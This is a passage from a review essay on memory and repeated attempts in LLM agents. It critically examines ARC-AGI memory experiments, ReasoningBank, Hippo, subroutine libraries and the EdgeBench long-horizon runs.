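| Situations and suggestions, fixed | 56.67 | 65.67 | 67.67 |
| Situations and suggestions, updated | 56.00 | 65.00 | 70.00 |
| Typed concepts, fixed | 59.33 | 67.33 | 70.83 |

Without retries, typed concepts scored 4.2 points higher than no memory, a difference of about four puzzles. Ho and colleagues report this 7.5% relative gain as their main result. The gain is fairly consistent between runs. With one attempt per puzzle, the three runs with typed concepts scored 49.0 to 49.5, and the three without memory scored 45.5 to 47.5.

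Typed concepts' lead over no memory shrank to 0.7 points with one retry and rose to 1.8 with two, but that rise is too small to interpret. By then, scores from individual runs overlapped, at 58.5, 60.5 and 66.0 with typed concepts and 59.0, 59.5 and 65.0 without memory. As Ho and colleagues emphasize, typed concepts stayed ahead of no memory at every number of retries and under every scoring rule, but the smallest of the nine leads was 0.17 points. The frozen cheatsheet scored slightly higher than typed concepts after two retries.

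Without memory, a single retry raised the score by 11.5 points, which was more than any of the memories added and nearly three times the gain from typed concepts without retries. Ho and colleagues attribute the shrinking lead to rediscovery, since a model with enough attempts will often come across an idea that memory would have supplied. On this account, memory mostly reduces the number of attempts a puzzle takes and does less to extend the range of puzzles the model can solve. Voyager's program library had a similar effect.

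The scores fit this explanation but do not establish it. After two retries, oracle@3 was 75.5 with typed concepts and 73.0 with no memory. Retries alone might not solve those two or three extra puzzles. However, three runs give only one oracle@3 score per condition, so its variability is unknown.

The comparison also isn't matched for compute. Ho and colleagues found that the memory systems and the baseline scored about the same for a given number of tokens, but they counted only the tokens spent on solving puzzles. That count leaves out the separate call to a reasoning model that chooses typed concepts.

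The selection step is essential when there are no retries. When Ho and colleagues put every typed concept into the context, the score fell from 59.33 to 55.17, the same as without memory, and the model used far more tokens. After two retries, selection changed the score by less than a point.

### What updating added

All the memories discussed so far in this experiment were fixed. The results show that notes on other people's solutions can help a model, but the model learned nothing from its own attempts. Comparing the two versions of the situation-and-suggestion memory tests self-improvement. Both began with the same seed notes, but the system updated only one of them, adding notes on its own solutions after every ten puzzles.

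This design isolates the effect of updates well. Both versions had the same model, number of retries and kind of feedback on failed programs, so none of these can explain a difference between them.

The updated memory scored 0.7 points lower than the fixed one both on the first pass and after one retry, but 2.3 points higher after two retries. Ho and colleagues suggest that the benefit takes time to appear because each pass finds new solutions, and the notes made from them help solve other puzzles. This explanation is plausible, and a self-improving system would show the same pattern in its early stages.

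But a difference of 2.3 points is not much evidence. The standard deviations were 2.52 for the fixed memory and 1.73 for the updated one. The three scores behind each average are not independent, because each comes from a pair of runs and any two pairs have a run in common. Even if they were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, so the gain would be only 1.3 standard errors. The overlap makes the true uncertainty larger. In the single-run scores, which don't have this overlap, the updated memory led by 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.2.

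The other scoring rules do not strengthen the case for updating the memory. Ho and colleagues compared both versions at three numbers of retries, counting one, two or three runs each time, which gives nine comparisons. The updated memory scored higher in four, lower in four and the same in one. Three of its four leads came after two retries, as the hypothesis predicts, but they share the same runs and so amount to little more than one observation.

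Between the first and second retries, the score rose by 5.0 points with the updated memory and by 5.7 points with the frozen cheatsheet. A gain of this size can therefore occur in this experiment without any learning between passes, so the updated memory's gain may not come from its accumulated notes.

The updated memory also did not clearly beat having no memory. After two retries, the model scored 70.0 with the updated memory and 69.0 without memory. When all three runs counted, it scored 72.0 with the updated memory and 73.0 without memory. Someone who could retry twice would have solved about as many puzzles without either version of the memory.

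Ho and colleagues did not test updates to the typed concepts, their more successful format, so their experiment does not show whether those would have improved with use.

### The seed notes

The 4.2-point lead comes entirely from the seed notes, since a fixed memory contains nothing else. The model without memory received neither the notes nor the human solutions behind them, so the lead measures how well o4-mini applies ideas from human solutions to new puzzles. A company could use the same method to turn its employees' past work into notes for a model, but any resulting gain would not be evidence that the model improves through its own experience.

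The seed notes may also have left little for the updates to add. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) point out that another researcher's programs can generate all 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles from 160 basic functions (the match with the number of seed solutions is a coincidence). They argue that the evaluation puzzles share these building blocks. If so, notes on 160 training puzzles probably already cover many of the common operations, and many of the new notes would have repeated old ones. On its first pass, o4-mini solved about 46 of the 100 puzzles per run, so updating added notes on that many solutions to a memory built from 160.

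Starting the updated memory empty would have tested whether the model's own solutions help, since any lead over no memory would have come from them. Every memory that Ho and colleagues tested started with seeds from human solutions, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit that self-written notes would have in a domain without such solutions. A larger set of harder puzzles would also help, because Ho and colleagues acknowledge that only a few of the 100 puzzles were hard enough to need memory but easy enough for memory to make a difference.

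### A puzzle's own notes, order and batches

With repeated passes, the system may already have notes on the puzzle it is retrying, as in the banking experiment. This problem does not arise in a stream. Ho and colleagues do not state whether their system hides its notes on a puzzle when it retries that puzzle.

Excluding a puzzle's own notes probably matters less here. The system writes notes only about attempts that pass its check, so a puzzle that still fails the check should not have any. The exception is a program that fits the examples but fails on the new input. Notes on that program would describe a wrong rule and could lead the model back to it on a later attempt. Excluding a puzzle's own notes would be a simple precaution, and it would make any gain from updates easier to interpret as transfer between puzzles.

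The order of the puzzles also matters. If solving puzzle 12 produces a note that helps solve puzzle 80, the system benefits in the first pass only if puzzle 12 comes first. Updating in batches reduces the benefit further, because puzzles in the same batch can't use one another's notes. With 100 puzzles and an update after every ten, the first ten see only the seed notes, and the last ten can use notes from the 90 before them. On average, a puzzle in the first pass can use notes from 45 others. More frequent updates would make more notes available, but the system would have to run fewer puzzles at the same time.

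From the second pass onward, the model can use notes from the whole set on every puzzle, which is a reason to expect updates to help more on later passes, as Ho and colleagues propose. By the same reasoning, updates should help a little on the first pass, especially toward the end, but the first-pass scores show no such gain. Ho and colleagues kept the memory fixed in their other experiments partly to avoid the effects of order. They tested only one update interval, so we can't tell from their results how much the order or the batch size changed the outcome.

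### Tracing solutions to notes

Ho and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that notes caused solutions. They compared the cheatsheet with typed concepts, keeping both fixed and placing each in the context in full. Over all runs, the two systems solved the same number of puzzles, but each solved five that the other did not. The researchers then read the notes for an idea that could explain each of these ten solutions. They found one for all five puzzles solved only with typed concepts, and for two of the five solved only with the cheatsheet.

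The researchers take this as a sign that typed concepts contribute to the solutions, while more of the cheatsheet's successes may be luck. The finding is suggestive but rests on a difference of three puzzles. They knew which system had produced each solution, and a large collection of general concepts is more likely than a single document to contain something that fits a solution after the fact. They say they cannot establish that the notes caused the solutions.

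A placebo test like that of Zhao and colleagues, repeated many times on each puzzle, would be stronger evidence. To support the claim about self-improvement, the test would have to use a concept from the model's own earlier solution to a different puzzle. The ten solutions that Ho and colleagues traced all involved fixed memories, so they aren't evidence that notes written during the passes helped.

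### Later tests of repeated updates

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on similar puzzles and found that repeated memory updates can hurt performance. The researchers took 19 generated ARC-style puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it turn them into notes. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles. When it updated the notes after each puzzle and repeated the whole set ten times, it solved only 52.6% of them.

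The starting score of 100% exaggerates the drop, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, sometimes perhaps by luck. Their larger test gives a better estimate, with ten complete runs on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles cannot explain the fall between the first and tenth passes, since both used the same ones. The standard deviations were about five points, so a fall of nearly 17 points is well beyond the usual variation between runs.

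Zhang, Lin and colleagues also changed what the model could do during an update. The table shows accuracy after 400 updates on a related set of puzzles.

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Can rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, and sees the old ones while writing | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but does not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
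| Keeps the original solutions and writes no notes | 76.6% |

Rewriting the notes did the most harm. Showing the model old notes while it wrote also hurt, apparently because mistakes in them influenced the new ones. Even the best way of writing notes did worse than keeping the original solutions.

ArcMemo's situation-and-suggestion memory only adds entries, without considering existing ones, so it resembles the least harmful way of writing notes in the table. This may be why updating it did little damage. The typed concepts involve reading and revising old entries, which resembles the most harmful way, so it would be risky to assume that updating them would have produced a larger gain than updating the simpler notes did. The comparison is uncertain because Zhang, Lin and colleagues put every note into the context, while ArcMemo selects a few, which might keep many bad notes away from the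 model.

Newer models had the same problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four of them inspect, revise and delete entries in their own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%. GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points below its starting score. The peak scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked them afterward from a series of noisy measurements.

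Repetition can also make notes too narrow. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles of one type, its performance stayed stable on exact repeats but fell sharply on simple variations. Scores could therefore rise over repeated passes even as the memory becomes less useful for new problems.

*Continual-ARC* tests for this directly. Lenton and colleagues built a stream of 200 items from 25 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so each puzzle appeared eight times, always with a new input grid. The system could therefore reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. They penalized the system for every wrong answer and every example it requested. Afterward, they froze the memory and measured how much it reduced these penalties on the 25 familiar puzzles and on 100 unseen ones.

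GLM-5.3 Flash cut its costs by 74% on the familiar puzzles when it was explicitly instructed to write, check and save a program for each puzzle. On the unseen puzzles, it cut costs by 7%, with a confidence interval from −2% to 16%. None of the note-taking systems in the study measurably reduced costs on unseen puzzles. The memory held solutions to only 25 puzzles, compared with ArcMemo's 160 seeds, so it may have been too small to cover the building blocks the puzzles share.

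Without those instructions, the same model saved much less even on familiar puzzles, partly because the harness selected memory entries poorly. GLM-5.3 Flash had written a rule for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six entries at a time and chose them before the next puzzle was known. Those six included the right rule on 40 of 154 returns to a puzzle.

### Where ARC-AGI scores stand now

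AI systems have become much better at these puzzles since Ho and colleagues ran their experiment. The experiment left out ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor that appeared during the project, partly because the best systems still scored below 30% on it. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported 24% for the winner of its annual competition and 37.6% for the best commercial model. In the 2026 results, released on December 4, four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). o4-mini's two-point gains on the easier ARC-AGI-1 are therefore weak evidence of what current models could do with a memory.

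The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games with no stated rules or goals, so a player has to learn while playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Faisal reports that on this harness Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. With an adapter that also preserves its reasoning state between moves, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%. What the harness preserves can evidently affect scores a great deal, although here it helps within one game and does not carry lessons between games.

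Some recent agents store their findings in a form they can check. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without any weights being trained on the test games. The agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also keeps its rules as scripts. It can run each script against a complete record of the game, and a mismatch shows that the rule needs revision. An earlier version of this agent kept prose notes and condensed 2,416 entries into 106.

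## Extra attempts with and without memory

A system with memory uses computation to judge attempts, write notes and read them. That computation could instead be used for more attempts without memory. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on simulated shopping tasks. One attempt with memory succeeded more often than five attempts without it when a model had to pick the best of the five. If a success could always be recognized, the five attempts would have done slightly better. Ouyang and colleagues also found that extra attempts lead to better notes, and later work suggests that this depends on comparing the attempts with one another.

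### From workflows to strategies

ReasoningBank's main predecessor is *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), a method for agents that use websites. The memory starts with documentation of basic actions such as clicking and typing. After the agent completes some tasks, a model reads the instructions and the steps the agent took, and extracts workflows, which are templates for sequences of actions. A workflow might list the steps for finding an order by its number, with a blank where the number goes. The system then shows the agent relevant workflows on later tasks.

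This memory stays fairly small because, as *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) points out, it grows with the variety of workflows rather than the number of attempts. In the long software sequence that Song and colleagues ran, Agent Workflow Memory held 270 entries after 400 tasks, and ReasoningBank held 665.

Workflows come only from successful attempts, and they record what the agent did more than why it worked. ReasoningBank stores general strategies and learns from failures too. It handles each task in five steps:

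1. The system converts the task description into an embedding, finds the most similar earlier task and puts the notes from that task into the context.
2. The agent attempts the task, stating at each step whether it will use the notes.
3. The same model acts as a judge. It reads the record of the attempt and the final state of the page, then labels the attempt a success or a failure without seeing the correct answer.
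4. The model writes up to three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. After a success, the notes explain why the approach worked. After a failure, they explain how to avoid the mistake.
5. The system adds the notes to the memory, without editing or removing old ones.

In one task, the agent had to find the date of the user's first purchase on a shopping site. Without memory, it looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest order. With a note from an earlier task, it went through the full order history and found the right date.

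Learning from failures seems to help. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with notes from successes alone and 49.7% with notes from failures as well. Agent Workflow Memory did worse when it received failures, falling from 44.4% to 42.2%. The judge in ReasoningBank was right only 72.7% of the time, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar scores. Using notes from four earlier tasks instead of one lowered the score from 49.7% to 44.4%.

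### Results on WebArena

Ouyang and colleagues tested three models on 684 WebArena tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, notes from five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 |

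With one attempt per task, ReasoningBank added between 4.6 and 8.3 points while using few extra tokens. An average task took about 50,800 tokens without memory and 53,100 with ReasoningBank, including 2,200 for judging and 1,600 for writing notes. The attempts became slightly shorter, which offset part of this overhead. Agent Workflow Memory used about 59,400 tokens and gained less, although Ouyang and colleagues gave it the same retrieval and storage as ReasoningBank, so what the model extracts from its attempts seems to matter.

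For the last column, the agent made five attempts at every task, and the model wrote notes from all five. Only one of the five, picked at random, counts toward the score, so the extra attempts cannot raise it directly. The further gain of 2.4 to 3.0 points must come from better notes or chance, and chance is unlikely because the score rose for all three models in each of the five groups of tasks. But the gain is small given that the agent made five times as many attempts.

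### Two ways to learn from more attempts

Ouyang and colleagues call this combination memory-aware test-time scaling. Test-time scaling means spending more inference compute on each task. Their method has two forms.

In the parallel form, the agent makes *k* separate attempts at a task with the same notes in its context. The model then reads all *k* trajectories together, considers why some succeeded and others failed, and writes at most five notes. In the sequential form, the agent makes one attempt, then repeatedly checks and corrects it, where *k* is the number of rounds. The system keeps what the agent writes during these checks as material for its notes, because this text can include mistakes and corrections that the final answer does not show.

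Ouyang and colleagues varied *k* from one to five on the 187 shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the parallel test, the same model read the finished attempts and picked one to submit. The success rate rose from 49.7% at *k* = 1 to 55.1% at *k* = 5 with memory, and from 39.0% to 42.2% without it. In the sequential test, the success rate reached 54.5% with memory but stayed between 37.4% and 40.6% without it, so repeated checking alone did little or nothing.

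Comparing the attempts also seemed to help. When the system wrote notes on each parallel attempt separately, it scored 52.4% at *k* = 5, solving about five fewer tasks than when it compared the attempts.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that good memory makes extra attempts more productive. Their scores allow a closer look at how.

| Which of the five parallel attempts counts | No memory | With memory |
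|---|---|---|
| One picked at random | 39.0 | 53.0 |
| One picked by the model | 42.2 | 55.1 |
| Any that succeeds | 52.4 | 62.1 |

Without memory, a single attempt scored 39.0%, which is also what a random pick among several attempts should average. Letting the model choose among its attempts added 3.2 points. With memory, the score rose by 5.4 points between *k* = 1 and *k* = 5. Better notes account for 3.3 of those points, since they raised the success rate of a random attempt from 49.7% to 53.0%. The model's choice among the attempts added the other 2.1. Memory therefore did not make choosing among attempts more useful. Extra attempts helped more with memory because they also served as material for notes. Each of these differences amounts to only four to six tasks, so the exact split is uncertain.

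The two curves are matched on the number of attempts but not on total tokens. At *k* = 5, the system with memory also has to read five trajectories and write notes about them, and Ouyang and colleagues give token totals only for single attempts. This overhead cannot explain the main result, because a single attempt with memory used about a fifth of the tokens of five attempts without it, and its success rate was 7.5 points higher than that of the attempt the model picked from the five.

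Results with newer models are much less favorable. Song and colleagues ran ReasoningBank with memory-aware scaling on WebArena, and gave it the correct answers to earlier tasks while it built its memory. It scored only 0.2 points higher than having no memory with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.8 to 1.5 points higher with three other models. This is consistent with the test by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which a plain agent with extra steps did at least as well as agents with memory.

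### Choosing the right attempt

An oracle@k score counts the tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts, so it can be higher than the success rate a user gets. If an agent succeeds in one of eight attempts at a task, oracle@8 counts the task as solved, but a user who receives one of those attempts at random has a one-in-eight chance of getting the right result.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was not good at picking the right attempt from several. On the shopping tasks without memory, a perfect choice among five attempts would have raised the score from 39.0% to 52.4%. The model's own choice raised it to 42.2%, about a quarter of the possible gain. The fraction was about the same with memory.

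The quality of this choice determines whether memory or extra attempts are the better use of computation. One attempt with ReasoningBank scored 49.7%, slightly worse than five plain attempts with a perfect check. It did better than five plain attempts with the model choosing, and used much less computation. In programming, where good tests often exist, trying again may therefore be the better option if tokens are cheap. A question about a customer's order history usually has no such test.

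On a website, even a perfect check may also come too late, after the attempts have already taken effect. Song and colleagues ran simultaneous attempts on separate copies of each site, so one attempt could not affect another. A real shop has no such copies, so an agent that tries eight times to place an order may place several orders.

The same gap appears in Song and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Sol without memory on four WebArena sites. With eight attempts per task, a user's success rate would be 64.3% with a random pick and 73.6% with a perfect choice. If the model closed a quarter of that gap, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, the rate would be between 66% and 67%. This estimate is rough because a stronger model may also be better at choosing among attempts.

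### Notes from eight attempts

Song and colleagues' own system, Hippo, makes eight attempts at each task and writes its notes from all of them. A judge examines every attempt, and the model writes a reflection on each one that failed, or that succeeded for the wrong reasons. The model then compares the attempts and writes one candidate note, which describes a decision and when it applies. Finally, it checks the candidate against similar entries in memory, and adds or deletes entries to remove overlaps and conflicts. On a later task, the system finds the five most similar entries, and the model selects one that applies, or none.

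With these notes, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate per attempt on the same four sites averaged 71.8%, 7.5 points higher than without memory. A single attempt with Hippo was therefore nearly as good as eight attempts without memory and a perfect check to pick out any success. The costs were also similar. With eight attempts at each task, the average task across all five WebArena sites cost $2.17 with Hippo and $1.93 without memory.

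However, the systems did not receive the same feedback. On WebArena, Hippo's judge received the correct answer to each task after the attempts, and its comments could reveal part of that answer to the model writing the notes. One task asked how much a customer had spent on food in a certain month. All eight attempts failed, and the judge explained that the total should include a share of the shipping charges. With the resulting note, the agent correctly answered a later question about spending on home decoration in all eight attempts, compared with none without memory. The lesson transferred to a new task, but the agent could not easily have discovered this rule through retries alone.

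The judge's access to correct answers cannot fully explain Hippo's gains. On the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 81.5% to 88.5% even though the judge saw neither the correct solution nor the official test result.

Hippo also provides the strongest evidence that how a system uses its attempts matters. When Song and colleagues had the model summarize the eight attempts separately and add every summary to memory, it scored 61.3% on WebArena, below the 64.2% it scored without memory. When the model compared the attempts before writing to memory, it scored 70.1%, and removing outdated entries raised the score to 72.9%. Comparison might not account for the whole difference, because the separate summaries may also have differed in number and length.

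The most useful notes came from tasks with a mixture of successes and failures. Song and colleagues grouped later tasks by the attempts behind the note they received:

| Attempts behind the note | Later tasks | Gain over no memory, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 183 | 3.3 |
| Most failed | 140 | 13.0 |
| Half failed | 24 | 55.8 |
| Most succeeded | 124 | 23.0 |

This pattern fits the idea that a model learns most by comparing what worked with what did not. But the groups contain different tasks. A note based on eight failures will usually be used on a similar task, which may be too hard for the agent with or without advice. Song and colleagues also did not test other numbers of attempts, so their results do not show whether eight is better than four or two.

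### Tested corrections

The system in *COUNTERMEM* uses extra attempts to revise single actions. When a database query, a proof step or a code edit fails, the system proposes up to four small changes and tests each one from a copy of the same starting point. If a change improves the result, the system stores both versions of the action, the test results and a condition for reusing the change. For example, a query for people aged at least 18 might wrongly ask for ages above 18, and the correction should apply only when a later request also includes the boundary value. On new tasks, a small trained network picks one relevant record or none, while the language model stays frozen.

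*COUNTERMEM* compares systems on five kinds of task at an equal budget of 6 million tokens. Its system averaged 63.5, and ReasoningBank with memory-aware scaling averaged 55.7. This result provides little evidence about memory and extra attempts, because every system had a memory. The budget also excludes the training of the selector, and the paper does not specify which model and agent it used.

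The paper's control without memory used more tokens and still scored lower, but it was a weak baseline. In this control, a model picked one of five candidates before any of them ran, even though these tasks have checkers that could have tested all five. In three of the four combinations of agent and model, this scored lower on average than the agent's ordinary procedure.

In a better test from the same paper, the system tried changes to failed actions on the current task but stored nothing for later tasks. The average score rose by 7.1 points for one agent and 3.4 for another, compared with 18.5 and 8.2 when the system also stored corrections. More than half of the improvement therefore came from reusing corrections on new tasks, although the two versions may have used different numbers of tokens. The content of the records also mattered. When the system offered them at unrelated decisions,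 scores were about a point lower than with no memory.

### A library against twenty votes

*Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (Lei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares using memory with drawing more samples. Its system, ARISE, runs an agent once on a set of training problems and keeps the attempts with correct answers. A model labels the steps in these attempts and groups similar ones. For the most common groups, it writes up to five subroutines, which are plain-language procedures that the agent can call by name. Each call goes to a separate copy of the model, which receives the procedure and the problem but not the agent's earlier reasoning. The subroutines stay fixed during testing, and all the test problems are new.

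The comparison used DeepSeek-V3 on two kinds of story puzzle. In one, the model must identify a murderer. In the other, it must work out where a character believes an object is, which may differ from where the object actually is. Without a library, the model answered each puzzle 20 times, and the most common answer counted as its final answer.

| Method | Murder mysteries (100) | Object placement (106) |
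|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60.0 | 39.6 |
| Majority of 20 answers | 66.0 | 45.3 |
| Subroutine library | 75.0 | 68.9 |

Voting helps when a model's mistakes vary and its most common answer is right, but it cannot correct a mistake the model makes most of the time. If the model usually fails to track which characters saw an object move, 20 answers will mostly repeat the error. Several of the learned subroutines include this tracking step, which may explain why the library helped so much more on these puzzles.

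The lead on murder mysteries is less certain. Over three runs, the library averaged 71.0% on them, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so its lead over voting may be closer to five points than nine. On object placement, it averaged 68.9%, still far ahead of voting. Lei and colleagues do not report how much compute the 20 votes used, so the comparison is not matched for compute. The library also benefited from correct answers to the training problems, which voting did not use.

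Each call to a subroutine in the library gives the model both learned instructions and another round of reasoning. To separate the two effects, Lei and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same number of tools but removed the learned names and instructions. On murder mysteries, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 84.0%, so most of the benefit there may have come from the extra calls. On object placement, it fell from 73.6% to 51.9%, about the same as the original agent without a library, so the benefit there depended on the learned procedures.

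## Accumulated experience on a single problem

Language models with fixed weights clearly improve while they work on one problem if they can keep their earlier work and see how it scored. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that memory helps across problems, and researchers have measured the improvement continuing over many hours. But these experiments do not test whether experience with one problem helps a model solve a different one.

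### Twelve hours on one task

In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance Seed ran AI agents for 12 hours at a time on 134 difficult tasks. The tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, writing proofs that a computer can check, and playing the video game NetHack. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task for which the researchers recorded their time.

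The agent gets feedback by running its own tests, which it can do without limit, and by submitting its work to a judge, which runs hidden tests in a separate environment and returns a score or a diagnosis. The agent's files remain throughout the run. When its context fills up, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. The agent therefore accumulates experience only in its files and its context.

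The experiment covered five models from the first half of 2026, with three runs per task. The table gives the best score so far at each point, averaged over all tasks on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
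| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when its time doubled from two hours to four, and another 4.1 points when the time doubled again to eight. GLM-5.1 gained about the same from both doublings, 4.4 and 4.5 points, but the second doubling added four hours instead of two, so the model improved about half as much per added hour.

### A curve for improvement over time

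Zhu and colleagues found that each model's average score closely follows this curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the best score reached by time $t$, and $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling it approaches over time, so on this curve a frozen model cannot improve without limit. The midpoint $t_{\text{mid}}$ is when the score reaches half the ceiling, and $\beta$ determines how steeply it rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time, and Zhu and colleagues call it a log-sigmoid.

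For example, the curve through Opus 4.8's scores at two, four and eight hours has a ceiling of about 54, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a $\beta$ of about 1.06. It predicts 51.3 at 12 hours, which matches the measured score, and about 52 at 16 hours. Doubling the time from eight to 16 hours would therefore add only about two points.

The curve follows from an equation for the rate of progress. Let $x = S/S_{\max}$ be the share of the reachable score that the agent already has. The equation is

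$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta\,x(1-x)$$

The left side measures progress per proportional increase in time, such as a doubling, rather than per hour. On the right, $x$ represents what the agent has achieved, which helps it achieve more, and $1-x$ represents what remains. Progress is slow when the agent has little to build on or little left to achieve, and fastest at $x = 1/2$.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by $x(1-x)$. The left side is then the rate of change of $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, which must equal the constant $\beta$. Since $x = 1/2$ at the midpoint, where this logarithm is zero,

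$$\log\frac{x}{1-x} = \beta\log\frac{t}{t_{\text{mid}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{t}{t_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

Solving for $x$ and multiplying by $S_{\max}$ gives the fitted curve. The ratio $x/(1-x)$ is the score already obtained divided by the score still to come. If $\beta$ is 1, this ratio doubles whenever the time doubles. An agent with half of the reachable score after one hour would have two-thirds after two hours, four-fifths after four and eight-ninths after eight.

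Zhu and colleagues derive the rate equation from a model of how agents make progress, which rests on four main assumptions:

1. A task's score consists of many small units, such as tests passed or steps of a proof. Each unit the agent completes stays completed and makes related units easier.
2. The help that completed units give to the remaining ones depends only on how much of the score is in each group. This produces the factor $x(1-x)$. It fails if one difficult step blocks everything after it.
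3. Each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, while the agent searches at a steady rate. The difficulty it can reach then grows with the logarithm of time.
4. Different tasks have similar midpoints and similar values of $\beta$. Otherwise, their average will generally not follow the same curve.

The fourth assumption looks doubtful. On some tasks the agents improved steadily, while on others they made no progress for hours and then jumped ahead. The derivation shows that a process that fits the assumptions would produce the curve, but Zhu and colleagues did not observe the process itself.

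### How much the fit proves

For all five models, the log-sigmoid curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in the average score over 12 hours. It also fits longer runs with fewer models, of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. But a smooth rising line is easy to fit with three adjustable numbers, and three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. On the 100-point scale, the typical error was 0.39 points for the log-sigmoid and between 0.40 and 0.41 for the others. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone are not enough to choose between the curves, and they prefer the log-sigmoid because of the theory behind it.

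If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it within $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is a special case of the Weibull curve, one of the rival curves. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the improvement whether the agents learned from experience or just had more chances to succeed.

Zhu and colleagues fitted the log-sigmoid to the first 6.5 hours and used it to forecast scores for the rest of the run. The typical error was below one point for every model. Such accuracy is useful for planning a long run, but the forecast was fairly easy because scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12.

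### One long run against six restarts

To separate the effect of experience from luck, Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions, each allowing 12 hours per task. In one condition, the agent worked continuously and kept its files, context and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of six attempts scored 36.1.

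This is the most important result in the study. Both conditions used the same model and total time, and both were scored on their best result, so extra tries cannot explain the 6.9-point difference. The test covers only one model and one way of dividing the time, and the researchers do not report whether the two conditions used the same number of tokens.

The result also does not show what kind of experience helped, because each restart deleted both the agent's unfinished work and its knowledge of the task. An agent rewriting git has to build a basic working version before it can improve anything, and with restarts it has to do this six times. Some of the 6.9 points must therefore come from keeping the code.

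Another experiment suggests that saved files can preserve most of the useful experience. On 14 tasks, Zhu and colleagues tested a harness that started a new session with an empty context at least every two hours. Each new session could use the existing files, a progress note and the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with this harness and 42.6 in an ordinary continuous run, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1 respectively. Clearing the context but keeping the files and notes did not lower either model's average score, though results on individual tasks varied widely.

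One of GPT-5.5's runs on the gravitational-wave task shows how the improvement happened. The agent made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours. The judge scored each part of the answer separately, which led the agent to focus on its estimate of how the two merging objects moved, the part with the largest weight in the overall score. It adjusted the masses in its model, and the score for that part rose from 64 to 89. By the end of the run, its overall score had risen from 42.8 to 67.0. A correction like this helps reconstruct that particular signal, but most of it would be useless on another task.

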